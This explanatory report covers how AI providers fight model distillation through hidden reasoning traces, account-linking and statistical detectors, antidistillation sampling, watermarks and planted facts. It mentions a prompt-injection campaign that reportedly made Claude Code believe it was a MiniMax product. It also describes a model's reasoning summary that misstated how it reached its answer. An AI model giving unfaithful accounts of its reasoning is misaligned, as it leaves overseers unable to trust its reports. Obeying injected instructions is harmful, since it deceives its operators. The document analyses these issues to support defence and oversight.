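Both the model and its defences changed between the two tests, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from binding, the classifiers or the model's own training. OpenAI has started adding some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model again would help to separate their effects. The results also depend on how inventive the six attackers were, and a well-paid human team might do better.

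Even so, the improvement would make distillation much harder. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. Collecting that many traces would take about 1.5 million attempts at a 54% success rate, but about 89 million at 0.9%, the better of the two remaining rates. Each failed attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice the account.

In October, Anthropic reported a reduction of 90 to 99 percent in what distillers obtain in practice. This measure is more relevant than a laboratory test, but it includes only the extraction Anthropic detects, so it would miss a distiller using a method the company has not recognised.

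### What customers lose

The new rules affect some ordinary software. If a developer's program replaces old messages with a summary, trims a long tool result or changes certain settings partway through a conversation, OpenAI discards the later reasoning and the model has to think again. The customer waits longer, pays for more tokens and may get a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add new messages without editing old ones, and to shorten conversations with its own tool, which preserves the reasoning that follows.

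Hiding reasoning also takes away one way for customers to supervise their agents, and better engineering won't solve that. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) argues that customers need to read the reasoning tokens they pay for. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following its instructions. A customer who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a database, instead of finding out from its actions afterwards.

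Summaries are meant to fill this gap, but they can mislead. Panfilov and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8's summary of its work on a competition problem with the trace they had recovered. The summary described an orderly derivation from the side lengths, but in the trace the model first recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, and only then tried to derive it. The researchers found many other unfaithful summaries without looking for them, but did not measure how common they are.

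Full traces are not always a reliable guide either. O'Shei accepts this, and some of the GPT reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered was barely legible. There is also a safety argument for hiding traces, because a model may reason through dangerous details that it leaves out of its answer. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, Opus 4.8's trace listed the weaknesses that car thieves exploit, but its answer gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft.

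For supervision, an imperfect trace is still better than a summary that may hide what the customer needs to see. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider no longer encrypting the traces of models that have fallen behind the frontier. Distillers would gain less from those traces, and many more people could check how the models reason. The proposal would do little for a company that runs its agents on the newest model. That company would still have to rely on the summary and on whatever monitoring the provider does.

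## Monitoring usage to find copying campaigns

Even if a provider hides its model's reasoning perfectly, distillers can still collect ordinary answers. To find distillers, the provider has to search its records for separate accounts that behave like a single customer. OpenAI and Anthropic do this and close accounts in large numbers. The hard part is to avoid closing the accounts of honest customers, who vastly outnumber distillers.

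### From a log entry to a closed account

When the law firm's software sends a contract to the model, the provider can log the time, account, API key, network address, model, settings and number of tokens. It can also log the user agent, a short label naming the program that sent the request. The sign-up record adds a payment card, a phone number and perhaps a device. If the provider also keeps the contract and the answer, it can see what the firm uses the model for, but this is the part of the log the firm is most likely to object to.

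A classifier then checks each request individually. This works best when distillers ask for something that honest customers rarely want. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract reasoning has two stages and has blocked requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning or write it inside particular tags. In a typical two-stage design, a fast check screens every request and a slower one re-examines those flagged. If the first flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the pair blocks 0.1% of honest requests.

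A simple text search can find some careless distillers. SecureWorld reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, using prompt injection (instructions slipped into a model's input). But neither a search nor a classifier will flag an ordinary request, such as one for the termination clauses in a contract, even if it comes from a distiller.

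The provider therefore also calculates statistics for each account, such as its hours of use and the share of its requests on one topic. The agencies' advisory recommends several signals, which SecureWorld and Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* describe. Honest customers can produce every one of them:

| Signal | Honest customer who would also produce it |
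|---|---|
| One account used from many network addresses and user agents | Someone who works from a phone, an office and several hotels |
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | A shop whose software answers customers at night |
| A new account that reaches maximum usage at once | A company moving a finished product from another provider |
| API usage out of proportion to the subscription | A heavy user on a cheap plan |
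| Thousands of queries or more on a single topic | A law firm reviewing its archive |
| Several accounts with similar registration and payment details | A company buying accounts for its staff |

Security Affairs notes that any one of these may mean nothing and that the agencies rely on the combination. That is sensible, but some honest customers also show several at once. A law firm that signs up on Friday and has its software review 20 years of contracts over the weekend shows at least three.

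The provider can find accounts that belong together by comparing their details and grouping those with enough in common. A shared detail is stronger evidence if unrelated customers rarely share it, so a shared payment card counts for more than a university's network address, which thousands of students may use. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was spreading requests across the accounts. Moonshot's operators mixed several types of account, which made their campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

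Suppose the copyist with 50,000 contracts divides them among 300 accounts, or about 167 each. No single account looks busy, but the accounts share 12 payment cards, send the same 40-word instruction, and all stop sending requests for an hour when the copyist's program crashes.

A large law firm might look similar to a copying campaign if its 300 lawyers share one company card and use the same instruction, circulated by email. A human reviewer can check whether the firm exists and whether its lawyers also ask about other things or question the answers they get. The provider can then do nothing, lower the accounts' limits, demand proof of identity, or close one account or the whole group. The agencies also recommend quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers.

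### Why limits on single accounts miss campaigns

The campaigns against Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 670 exchanges and four suspicious requests per account, respectively, which shows that a large operation can stay under any reasonable per-account limit.

Usage per account varies widely around the averages. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls hundreds of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each. Per-account limits may therefore catch the less careful operators. But Anthropic's February report describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Because such networks also serve unrelated customers, even a high-usage account may be sending mostly innocent requests.

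### Testing a window of traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published in June 2026, tests a batch of requests instead of judging each one separately. The batch, called a window, can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. The detector checks whether the mix of requests in the window differs from the mix that honest customers normally send.

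A small language model first turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a batch of past honest requests using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the honest batch) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

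Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, and pairs of honest requests have an average similarity of 0.30. A window of honest requests then scores 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. A window full of contract questions, each ordinary on its own, might have an average similarity of 0.50 within itself and 0.25 with the honest batch, which raises the score to 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

The researchers compared many pairs of honest batches and set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of the pairs stayed below. This required no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider rarely knows what the next campaign will look like. They compared each new window with 20 honest batches and averaged the scores, so that one unusual batch would not distort the result.

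They tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack requests with normal ones. The attack requests came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. The normal requests came from real chatbot conversations and standard language datasets. Each window held 1,500 requests. They also adapted six older methods to the same task. The best of these overall used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each request lies from typical honest ones.

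| Share of attack requests in the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older method finds more of the heavily diluted attacks, but it also flags one in seven honest windows. Another older detector, PRADA, was even less useful in its original form, which was designed for image models. It performed about as well as chance, flagging 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

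The detector needs large windows. In a further test on five of the pairings, with attack requests making up 5% of the traffic, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100. An account that sends four requests provides almost no data for it to analyze.

Grouping accounts before running the test helps much more than testing all traffic together. If the provider has already linked the copyist's 300 accounts, their 50,000 requests fill 33 windows with only attack traffic, which the detector caught every time in the experiment. Without grouping, the same requests scattered among 10 million others make up 0.5% of each window, a tenth of the lowest share tested.

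An attacker who knows about the detector can choose requests that look more like normal traffic. The researchers tested this with an attack on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When 5% of the requests in a window were attacks, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. This trade-off is encouraging, although the evidence comes from a single simple task. Distillers who send Claude their own users' conversations may not face this trade-off, because those requests are both natural and useful for training.

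Even at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, a provider handling a billion requests a day would get about 2,000 false alarms daily from about 670,000 windows. The rate is a rough estimate, since it corresponds to about six false alarms in 2,100 honest test windows. The researchers did not test the detector on a commercial provider's live traffic, and say their data do not cover the full range of languages, long conversations or requests that use tools. The last two gaps are serious because the campaigns against Claude mostly targeted long programming tasks with tools.

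### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 15,000 are hostile, the number of suspicious users OpenAI counted in July. Its detector catches 99% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

- Hostile accounts flagged: 0.99 × 15,000 = 14,850
- Honest accounts flagged: 0.01 × 9,985,000 = 99,850
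- Hostile share of flagged accounts: 14,850 / (14,850 + 99,850) ≈ 13%

If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would cut off nearly seven honest customers for each distiller. With 100 million accounts and the same 15,000 hostile ones, only about 1.5% of the flagged accounts would be hostile. Catching the last 1% of distillers would barely change these figures, whereas reducing false alarms changes them a lot:

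| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Number of honest accounts flagged | Hostile share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,850 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 9,985 | 60% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 94% |

Human review can prevent many wrongful bans, but it is slow. At ten minutes per account, the 114,700 flagged accounts in the first case would take about 19,000 hours, or nearly ten years of work for one person. The provider could run a second test on the flagged accounts. If the two tests had the same error rates and their errors were independent, the hostile share would rise from 13% of accounts flagged by the first test to about 94% of those flagged by both. In practice the errors probably overlap, because a legitimate customer like the law firm reviewing its archive looks odd in several ways at once.

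Anthropic's false alarm rate of under 0.1% is measured per request, not per account. If its classifier wrongly blocked exactly one honest request in 1,000, at random, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Closing accounts after their first blocked request would therefore cut off most honest customers who sent that many requests. Anthropic imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, which is a much better way to respond to blocked requests.

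A provider can reasonably automate steps it can easily undo, such as lowering a limit or asking for proof of identity. Permanent bans need stronger evidence, preferably from different kinds of data, such as a shared payment card and a repeated template. The provider also has to consider how much data it loses while it gathers that evidence. At the peak rate in Anthropic's September report, about 850 exchanges per account a day, a distiller gets about 70 exchanges from an account that lasts two hours and nearly 24,000 from one that lasts four weeks. If a false identity costs $30, it adds about 42 cents to each exchange on the two-hour account and about a tenth of a cent on the four-week account.

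### What enforcement has achieved

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. The company looks for links between accounts and acts against all the linked accounts together. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) gives the same weekly range and says OpenAI wants distillers to get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts by October, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

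These figures show that both companies are working hard at enforcement, but they don't measure how well it works. A high number of bans could mean better detection, more distillers or faster replacement of closed accounts. The two reports on OpenAI's figures give no count of accounts closed by mistake. If OpenAI closed 10,000 accounts a week and was right about 99% of them, it would still cut off about 5,200 honest customers a year.

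Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens. It admits that providers often have an incentive to tolerate distillers, who are paying customers and expensive to catch. Voluntary enforcement is therefore somewhat fragile, especially at a smaller provider that needs the money.

OpenAI also changed its rules to make enforcement easier. Since 20 November, its usage policies have prohibited customers from using its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Anyone who resells direct access to its models needs approval, so OpenAI can close an unapproved reseller's accounts without proving what the reseller's customers did with the answers. A company that only builds the model into a feature of its own app needs no approval.

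Some customers say these efforts have already led to their accounts being closed by mistake. On 8 November, 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reported a wave of complaints about closed accounts. Many of the accounts had been shared or used to resell access, but some owners said they had done neither, including one who used the free version to read academic papers. OpenAI had not explained the closures, so their connection with distillation is a guess. About a week earlier, the company had begun limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card.

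Appeals can take a long time, and two weeks without access could ruin a business whose product depends on the model. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" and restored with an apology 11 days later. In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Yobelock describes being banned for more than two weeks after running over 100 automated tests of prompts for marketing copy. Support staff allegedly said that no account existed under the email address OpenAI had sent the ban notice to. Nobody has verified Yobelock's story, but automated tests of one prompt could easily resemble a distiller's template.

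Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies had had mixed success detecting and preventing misuse in general, and that they had to weigh prevention against easy access.

### What providers share with one another

A distiller who spreads requests over several services leaves only part of the pattern in each company's log. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* says the Chinese companies avoid detection partly by using several remote cloud providers and aggregators. A company that hosts a model may therefore notice a campaign before the model's developer does. Microsoft noticed the suspected DeepSeek accounts on OpenAI's API in 2024, and both companies then blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

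Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It does not list the indicators, but in computer security the term usually covers details such as network addresses and characteristic text. OpenAI also shares what it learns about distillers' methods, and it briefed the Frontier Model Forum after the July campaign, according to Johnson. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google also takes part in this cooperation.

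In April, the White House planned to tell American companies about foreign distillation campaigns and help them coordinate, ASIS International reports. The agencies' September advisory called for sharing among model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. SecureWorld notes that it did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. Aggregators also have less reason to take part than developers, since nobody is copying their models.

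Sharing a method, such as the trick of moving encrypted reasoning into a new conversation, harms no honest customer. Sharing the details of suspected accounts is riskier. If three providers closed accounts based on one provider's list, a customer flagged by mistake would lose access to all three and might never learn why. With 13% accuracy, as in the example above, most people on the list would have been flagged by mistake. A provider that finds a match should therefore check its own records of the customer before closing the account.

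### Privacy and contracts that forbid storage

The methods that find copying campaigns also show the provider a lot about its honest customers. The law firm's requests contain its clients' contracts, and their timing shows when its staff work. A human reviewer checking whether the firm is a distiller may have to read documents that the firm has a duty to keep confidential.

Providers limit this exposure by deleting logs after a set time. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI normally kept API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic's consumer terms that year let it keep conversations flagged by its safety classifiers for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A 30-day log would just have covered OpenAI's four-week July campaign, but only about a third of one as long as Alibaba's, which ran from May to July.

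Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores none of their prompts or answers. The provider can still run a classifier while it processes a request and block the response. It can also keep the times, token counts and payment details it needs for billing, and use them to link accounts. But it can't compare new prompts with earlier ones, and a reviewer who receives an alert can't read the exchange that triggered it.

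The window detector needs only the embeddings, so a provider could in principle calculate them as requests arrive and discard the text. This reduces the risk, but an embedding can still reveal a good deal about what someone wrote. A strict contract would probably forbid storing embeddings too. The provider could instead build up each window in temporary memory and keep only its score, but it could not then retest old traffic with a better detector.

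Zero retention would suit a distiller very well, and a reseller with a zero-retention contract could hide many distillers at once. OpenAI's 2025 terms required customers to get approval for zero retention. It makes sense to demand more proof of identity and ownership from customers whose requests nobody will be able to inspect later. A hospital or law firm can easily provide that proof, but this approach doesn't help a private person who wants both anonymity and deletion.

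### Logging planned from the start and monitoring added later

Anthropic made data retention and linked cloud accounts conditions for joining its programme for vetted cybersecurity customers. Because members accept these terms before they get access, Anthropic does not have to renegotiate contracts or guess who is behind a request. But the programme is small, and many ordinary customers would refuse such conditions.

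OpenAI had to add much of its monitoring to a service that was already in use. After the July campaign, it strengthened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring, and in November it added the limits on shared devices and cards. Some measures work almost as well when added late. For example, a classifier that evaluates each request separately needs no record of earlier requests, so it works as soon as the provider switches it on.

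Linking accounts depends much more on old records. Suppose a provider discovers a campaign in July and only then starts to log user agents. It can find accounts that run the distiller's program after that, but not those that ran it in May and have since become inactive. Even a better detector couldn't find them this way, because the provider has no record of their user agents.

The way a provider stores account details can matter as much as whether it stores them. The last four digits of a payment card have only 10,000 possible values, so among 10 million accounts, about 1,000 share each value by chance. A match is therefore very weak evidence that two accounts use the same card. A scrambled fingerprint of the full card number would identify the same card on different accounts without exposing the number to staff. Storing fingerprints takes little extra work if the provider does it when building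 the payment system, but replacing four-digit records later means asking customers to enter their cards again.

Monitoring that starts late may also lack a clean sample of honest traffic to learn from. In tests, the window detector caught 59.7% of windows with 5% attack traffic when it learned from a clean sample, but only 31.0% when attack requests made up 1% of the sample. When they made up 5% of the sample, it caught almost none of those windows and wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest ones.

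Distillers have been collecting answers from American models since at least late 2024, according to the agencies, so a provider that starts monitoring now can't assume its past traffic is free of copying. It could build its sample of normal usage from customers it has vetted, as the researchers suggest, and update it cautiously. But if those customers are mostly banks and security firms, the detector may flag students and novelists as abnormal.

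## Altering responses to weaken or trace copies

Besides looking for distillers' accounts, a provider can change the text it sends to every customer. It can try to alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns less. Or it can leave a pattern in the answers that reappears in any model trained on them. The pattern gives the provider evidence for a lawsuit or a sanctions request, but does not weaken the copy. Both methods change what honest customers receive, and both have performed worse in later tests than in the papers that introduced them.

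### Antidistillation sampling

A model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes favouring the ones that would most harm a model trained on them.

The provider does not know what student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. For each token that could come next, the method estimates how the proxy's error on a chosen task would change after one training step on that token. This change, Δ, is positive if the token would make the proxy worse. The provider then picks each token with a probability proportional to

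exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At a temperature of 1, the formula multiplies each probability by e^(λΔ), and the provider rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the law firm's model has written "Clause 11 only" and is choosing between two verbs:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | λΔ | Probability × e^(λΔ) | After rescaling |
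|---|---|---|---|---|
| suspends | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.36 | 36% |
| pauses | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 64% |

The firm would hardly notice this change. But with a larger λ, the second term can outweigh the first. For example, a nonsense word with a probability of one in 10,000 and a λΔ of 8 gets a weight of about 0.30, which is comparable to the weights of sensible words.

Calculating Δ directly would take a training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by working out once which small shift in the proxy's weights would raise its error fastest. They keep a second copy of the proxy with that shift applied, and compare the two:

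Δ ≈ (log-probability from the shifted proxy − log-probability from the original proxy) / ε

ε is the size of the shift. Tokens to which the shifted copy assigns a higher probability are those that would push a student in the harmful direction. Generating each new token therefore takes only one extra run of each copy.

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with 3 billion weights. The student was less accurate after distillation than before, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature to make the teacher's output more random had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to about 20%.

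Accuracy understates what customers lose because it measures only whether the final answer is correct. In one sample, from a setting where the teacher scored about 71%, the reasoning for a problem about a painter's sales starts by repeating the word "fiber". It then includes the sentence "I'm not designed to help with painting charges or sales calculations" before reaching the correct answer. At a stronger setting, most of the text is fragments of English and Chinese.

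Savani and colleagues designed the method for reasoning traces, which the leading companies have since hidden from customers. A provider that hides its traces would have to apply the method to the visible answer, which the customer reads in full.

### Students that adapt

Savani and colleagues trained their student on every response exactly as it arrived, but a distiller can be more selective. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the student give more weight to the responses that helped it most. The researchers, from Stanford and other universities, also proposed a cheaper defence called product of experts, which blends the teacher's predictions with those of a small proxy:

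new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−γ) × (proxy's probability)^γ

With γ at 0, the teacher's output is unchanged, and larger values move it towards the proxy's. The blend suppresses tokens that the teacher finds much more likely than the small model does, since those probably contain the skill worth copying. The GSM8K results, with the same three models that Savani and colleagues used, were:

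| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by 5 points and an ordinary student's by 23. An adaptive student loses only about 5 points, roughly the same as the teacher, and the provider needs nearly three times as long to generate an answer. Product of experts does slightly better on both counts, and a Claude model rated its reasoning as easier to check. On MATH, a harder test, antidistillation sampling cut an ordinary student's score from 15% to 9%, but an adaptive student still reached 13%. Allouah and colleagues call these results a lower bound on what a distiller could recover, because their student could only reweight responses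 it already had.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, reached a similar conclusion by varying what the distiller could do. Lightly cleaning the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the three weakest settings they tested, a distiller that could make twice as many requests as it had questions lost almost nothing to the defence.

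A provider can't easily set a usage limit that stops a distiller from repeating queries after getting wrong answers. A defence that makes more answers wrong also forces honest customers to ask again, so the limit has to leave room for retries, which a distiller can use too.

The student gained about five more points when the API let customers write the opening of the model's response. DeepSeek offers this feature, and Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider therefore has to test the defence on its own API and repeat the test when the API changes.

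### What reinforcement learning undoes

Distillers are also likely to continue training their students after distillation. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on two small students before and after reinforcement learning. They used a teacher with 1.5 billion weights for the Qwen student and one with 7 billion for the Llama student. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests:

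| Training data from the teacher | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Defence that cuts the teacher's accuracy by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Defence that cuts it by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Defence that cuts it by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

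The cuts are relative, so a 10% cut would take a teacher from 80% to 72%.

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning erased the effect of the two weaker settings. The paper's title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is based on this result, but the test is weak. The same student reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone, and undefended distillation added only 0.3 points to the final score, so there was almost no gain for a defence to prevent.

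Distillation helped the Llama student more, adding 3.6 points, and in this case the defence worked. Students of the defended teacher finished about six points behind the student of the undefended one, and below the student that had copied nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. If so, honest customers would have had the same worse model, and the researchers doubt that any provider would accept even a 10% loss. At least on this evidence, the loss of quality for honest customers is a stronger objection to the method than reinforcement learning is.

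### A watermark that a student inherits

A provider can make copies of its model recognisable by biasing the model's word choice in a way that only the provider can check. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before each token, a hash function combines a secret key with the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary as a "green list". The model then adds a small amount to the logit of every green token. The list changes at each step, so the text looks ordinary, but green tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

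In 2024, Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on such text picks up a diluted form of the same bias. The provider can therefore test a suspect model by giving it n pieces of text and measuring g, the average probability that its next token is green. If the list covers a share γ of the vocabulary and the model has had no contact with marked text, g should be close to γ. When g is higher, Xu and colleagues calculate a cautious p-value:

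p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

The p-value is an upper limit on the chance that a model that isn't a copy would show such a large excess of green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 53% of the suspect model's tokens are green. With 1,000 tokens, p is 0.17, which is negligible evidence. With 10,000, it is about one in 66 million. The provider can therefore detect a faint bias by running a long test, but the test cannot identify a copy that has no bias.

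The simple watermark raises every green token equally, including words that make no sense in context. Xu and colleagues instead adjust each token's logit in proportion to

q × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q × L if it is not

Here q is a proxy model's probability for the token, and L is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a q of 0.4 gets a bias of 0.2, while one with a q of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. The method therefore mostly biases tokens that a student is likely to learn and use. On GSM8K, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. The method also beat the simple watermark on dialogue and programming.

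A p-value of 0.01 is still too weak to support an accusation. A provider that tested 100 models that were not copies, or one such model with 100 different keys, could expect about one result that low. To convince a court, the provider would need a much smaller value and proof that it had chosen the key beforehand, which it could perhaps establish by leaving a copy of the key with a third party.

Even a very small p-value shows only that the model learned from watermarked text, not who collected it. The text may have come from web pages where honest customers had posted the answers they received. The watermark would also miss much of the copying in which the teacher model grades a student model's work, because a grade contains too few tokens to carry a pattern.

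### Planted knowledge

A provider can also plant invented facts in its answers, much as some mapmakers have added fake streets to catch rivals who copy their maps. If a suspect model repeats an invented fact that appears nowhere else, it probably learned from the provider's answers. But an honest customer may believe it too, so the method suits trivial details better than medical or legal ones.

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) avoid giving false information by planting facts that are true but useless, such as details of obsolete medical theories. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its answer. A distiller's program that bases its next question on the last answer may then ask about that topic, and each planted topic leads to at least three more. In tests in medicine, finance and law with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, this reduced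 the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average.

The method works best on programs that choose questions this way, and less well on a distiller with a fixed list of prompts. Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for legitimate users, but they used questions from standard tests to stand in for those users' questions. Their detector checks for longer questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and sustained use, which are also typical of a student revising for an exam.

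Anthropic may have silently added fake tool definitions to the hidden instructions in some Claude Code sessions. The claim comes from a blog post, cited by Libon and colleagues, about the product's leaked source code. A model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that do not exist.

### Ten defences in one benchmark

Most of these results come from each defence's inventors, who chose their own models and tests. Liu's October 2026 benchmark compares six ways of copying a model and ten defences under the same conditions. Three of the defences try to detect suspicious requests, three weaken the training data, three mark it, and one examines a finished model for signs of copying.

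Liu tested the defences that alter responses against three of the six copying methods. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the student Qwen2.5-7B, and the copyist made 1,000 requests. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer to make its answers less useful for training a student, and Trace Rewriting edits the text after the teacher has written it. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

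| How the student learned | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers to a fixed list of prompts | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Imitating answers to generated prompts and follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest reduction was 3.5 points, and in two cases the student did slightly better with the defence than without it. However, the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to show a defence's effect. In separate tests with Llama models, a student that imitated answers to fixed prompts scored 60.7% after 100 requests and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundred times more data barely changed the score, spoiling the data can't change it much either.

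The results for watermarks are more worrying. The fingerprint that Xu and colleagues developed left no trace in two of the three students and gave a non-significant p-value of about 0.88 in the third. One likely reason is that 1,000 answers on mixed subjects are too few to leave a lasting bias. A second watermark, Radioactivity, gave a p-value of about 2.5 in 100 million for the student trained on follow-up questions, but a student trained on unmarked answers got almost exactly the same value. Something other than the watermark must have caused it, and a provider that relied on this test would have accused an innocent developer.

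Liu also tested whether paraphrasing the answers, or translating them into French and back, would remove the marks before training. Because the marks were barely detectable to begin with, the experiment provides little evidence about how well they survive. However, rewriting did make the copyist's student model less accurate. With answers carrying Xu and colleagues' fingerprint, the student's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% after paraphrasing and to 48.9% after translation.

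DuFFin, the defence that examines finished models, does not alter responses. It gives the suspect model 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often the answers match the teacher's. Liu compared three copies with four models that were not copies, and the copy matched the teacher more often in only two of the 12 pairings. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because three of the four other models came from the teacher's own Qwen family. But even against the fourth, from Mistral, only one of the three copies scored higher.

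### Secretly worse answers for suspected accounts

A provider can send altered responses only to accounts it suspects of copying its model, so most customers are unaffected. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend degrading answers for suspected accounts without telling their owners.

Providers have a practical reason to keep altered responses secret. A distiller whose account is closed knows it has been caught, so it buys another and tries to work out what gave it away. A distiller that doesn't know it has been detected may keep paying for bad data and train on it. Even the possibility of bad answers could force distillers to spend more on checking what they collect.

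Secret degradation works best on tasks where bad answers are hard to detect, such as contract analysis, but honest customers will struggle to detect them too. If the law firm reviewing its archive receives degraded answers, it may miss a termination clause and never learn why. If the provider closed the firm's account instead, the firm would at least know that it needed to appeal or find another provider.

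Even an accurate detector may flag more honest customers than distillers, and those customers would pay full price for a deliberately worse product. Detectors can also miss distillers. In Liu's benchmark, one detector caught every batch of generated follow-up questions but none of the batches from a fixed list.

Independent evaluators are especially likely to look suspicious because they open new accounts and send thousands of similar prompts on one subject, often around the clock. If the provider degraded the answers they received, their published scores would understate the model's ability, and a safety test could miss a dangerous skill that ordinary customers can still use. The provider could exempt evaluators who register, but it would then know who was testing the model and could treat them better than other users, which anonymous testing is meant to prevent.

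A provider could reduce these harms without revealing which accounts it suspects. Its terms could say that it may alter answers for suspected distillers. It could have a human reviewer approve each case and keep a record of every altered answer, so that it can warn and refund customers it later clears. It could also shorten explanations instead of adding errors, since shorter explanations are less useful for training a copy but aren't false. Deliberate errors are very hard to justify when the provider could ask for proof of identity or lower the account's usage limit instead.

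### When each method has to start

A provider has to add a watermark before an answer leaves its servers. If it starts in December, it cannot use the watermark to trace a model trained on answers collected the previous July. It also has to keep its old keys and a record of when it used each one, because a suspect model may not appear until a year later. If it uses invented facts to identify copies, it likewise has to add them in advance and keep a record of when it used each one.

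A provider can start using antidistillation sampling or product of experts at any time, but they protect only the answers given after that. Customers of an existing service are also more likely to notice the loss of quality, because they can compare the new answers with the old ones. Measures aimed at single accounts, such as degraded answers or Dai and Dong's planted topics, are the easiest to add late, if the provider can already identify suspects.

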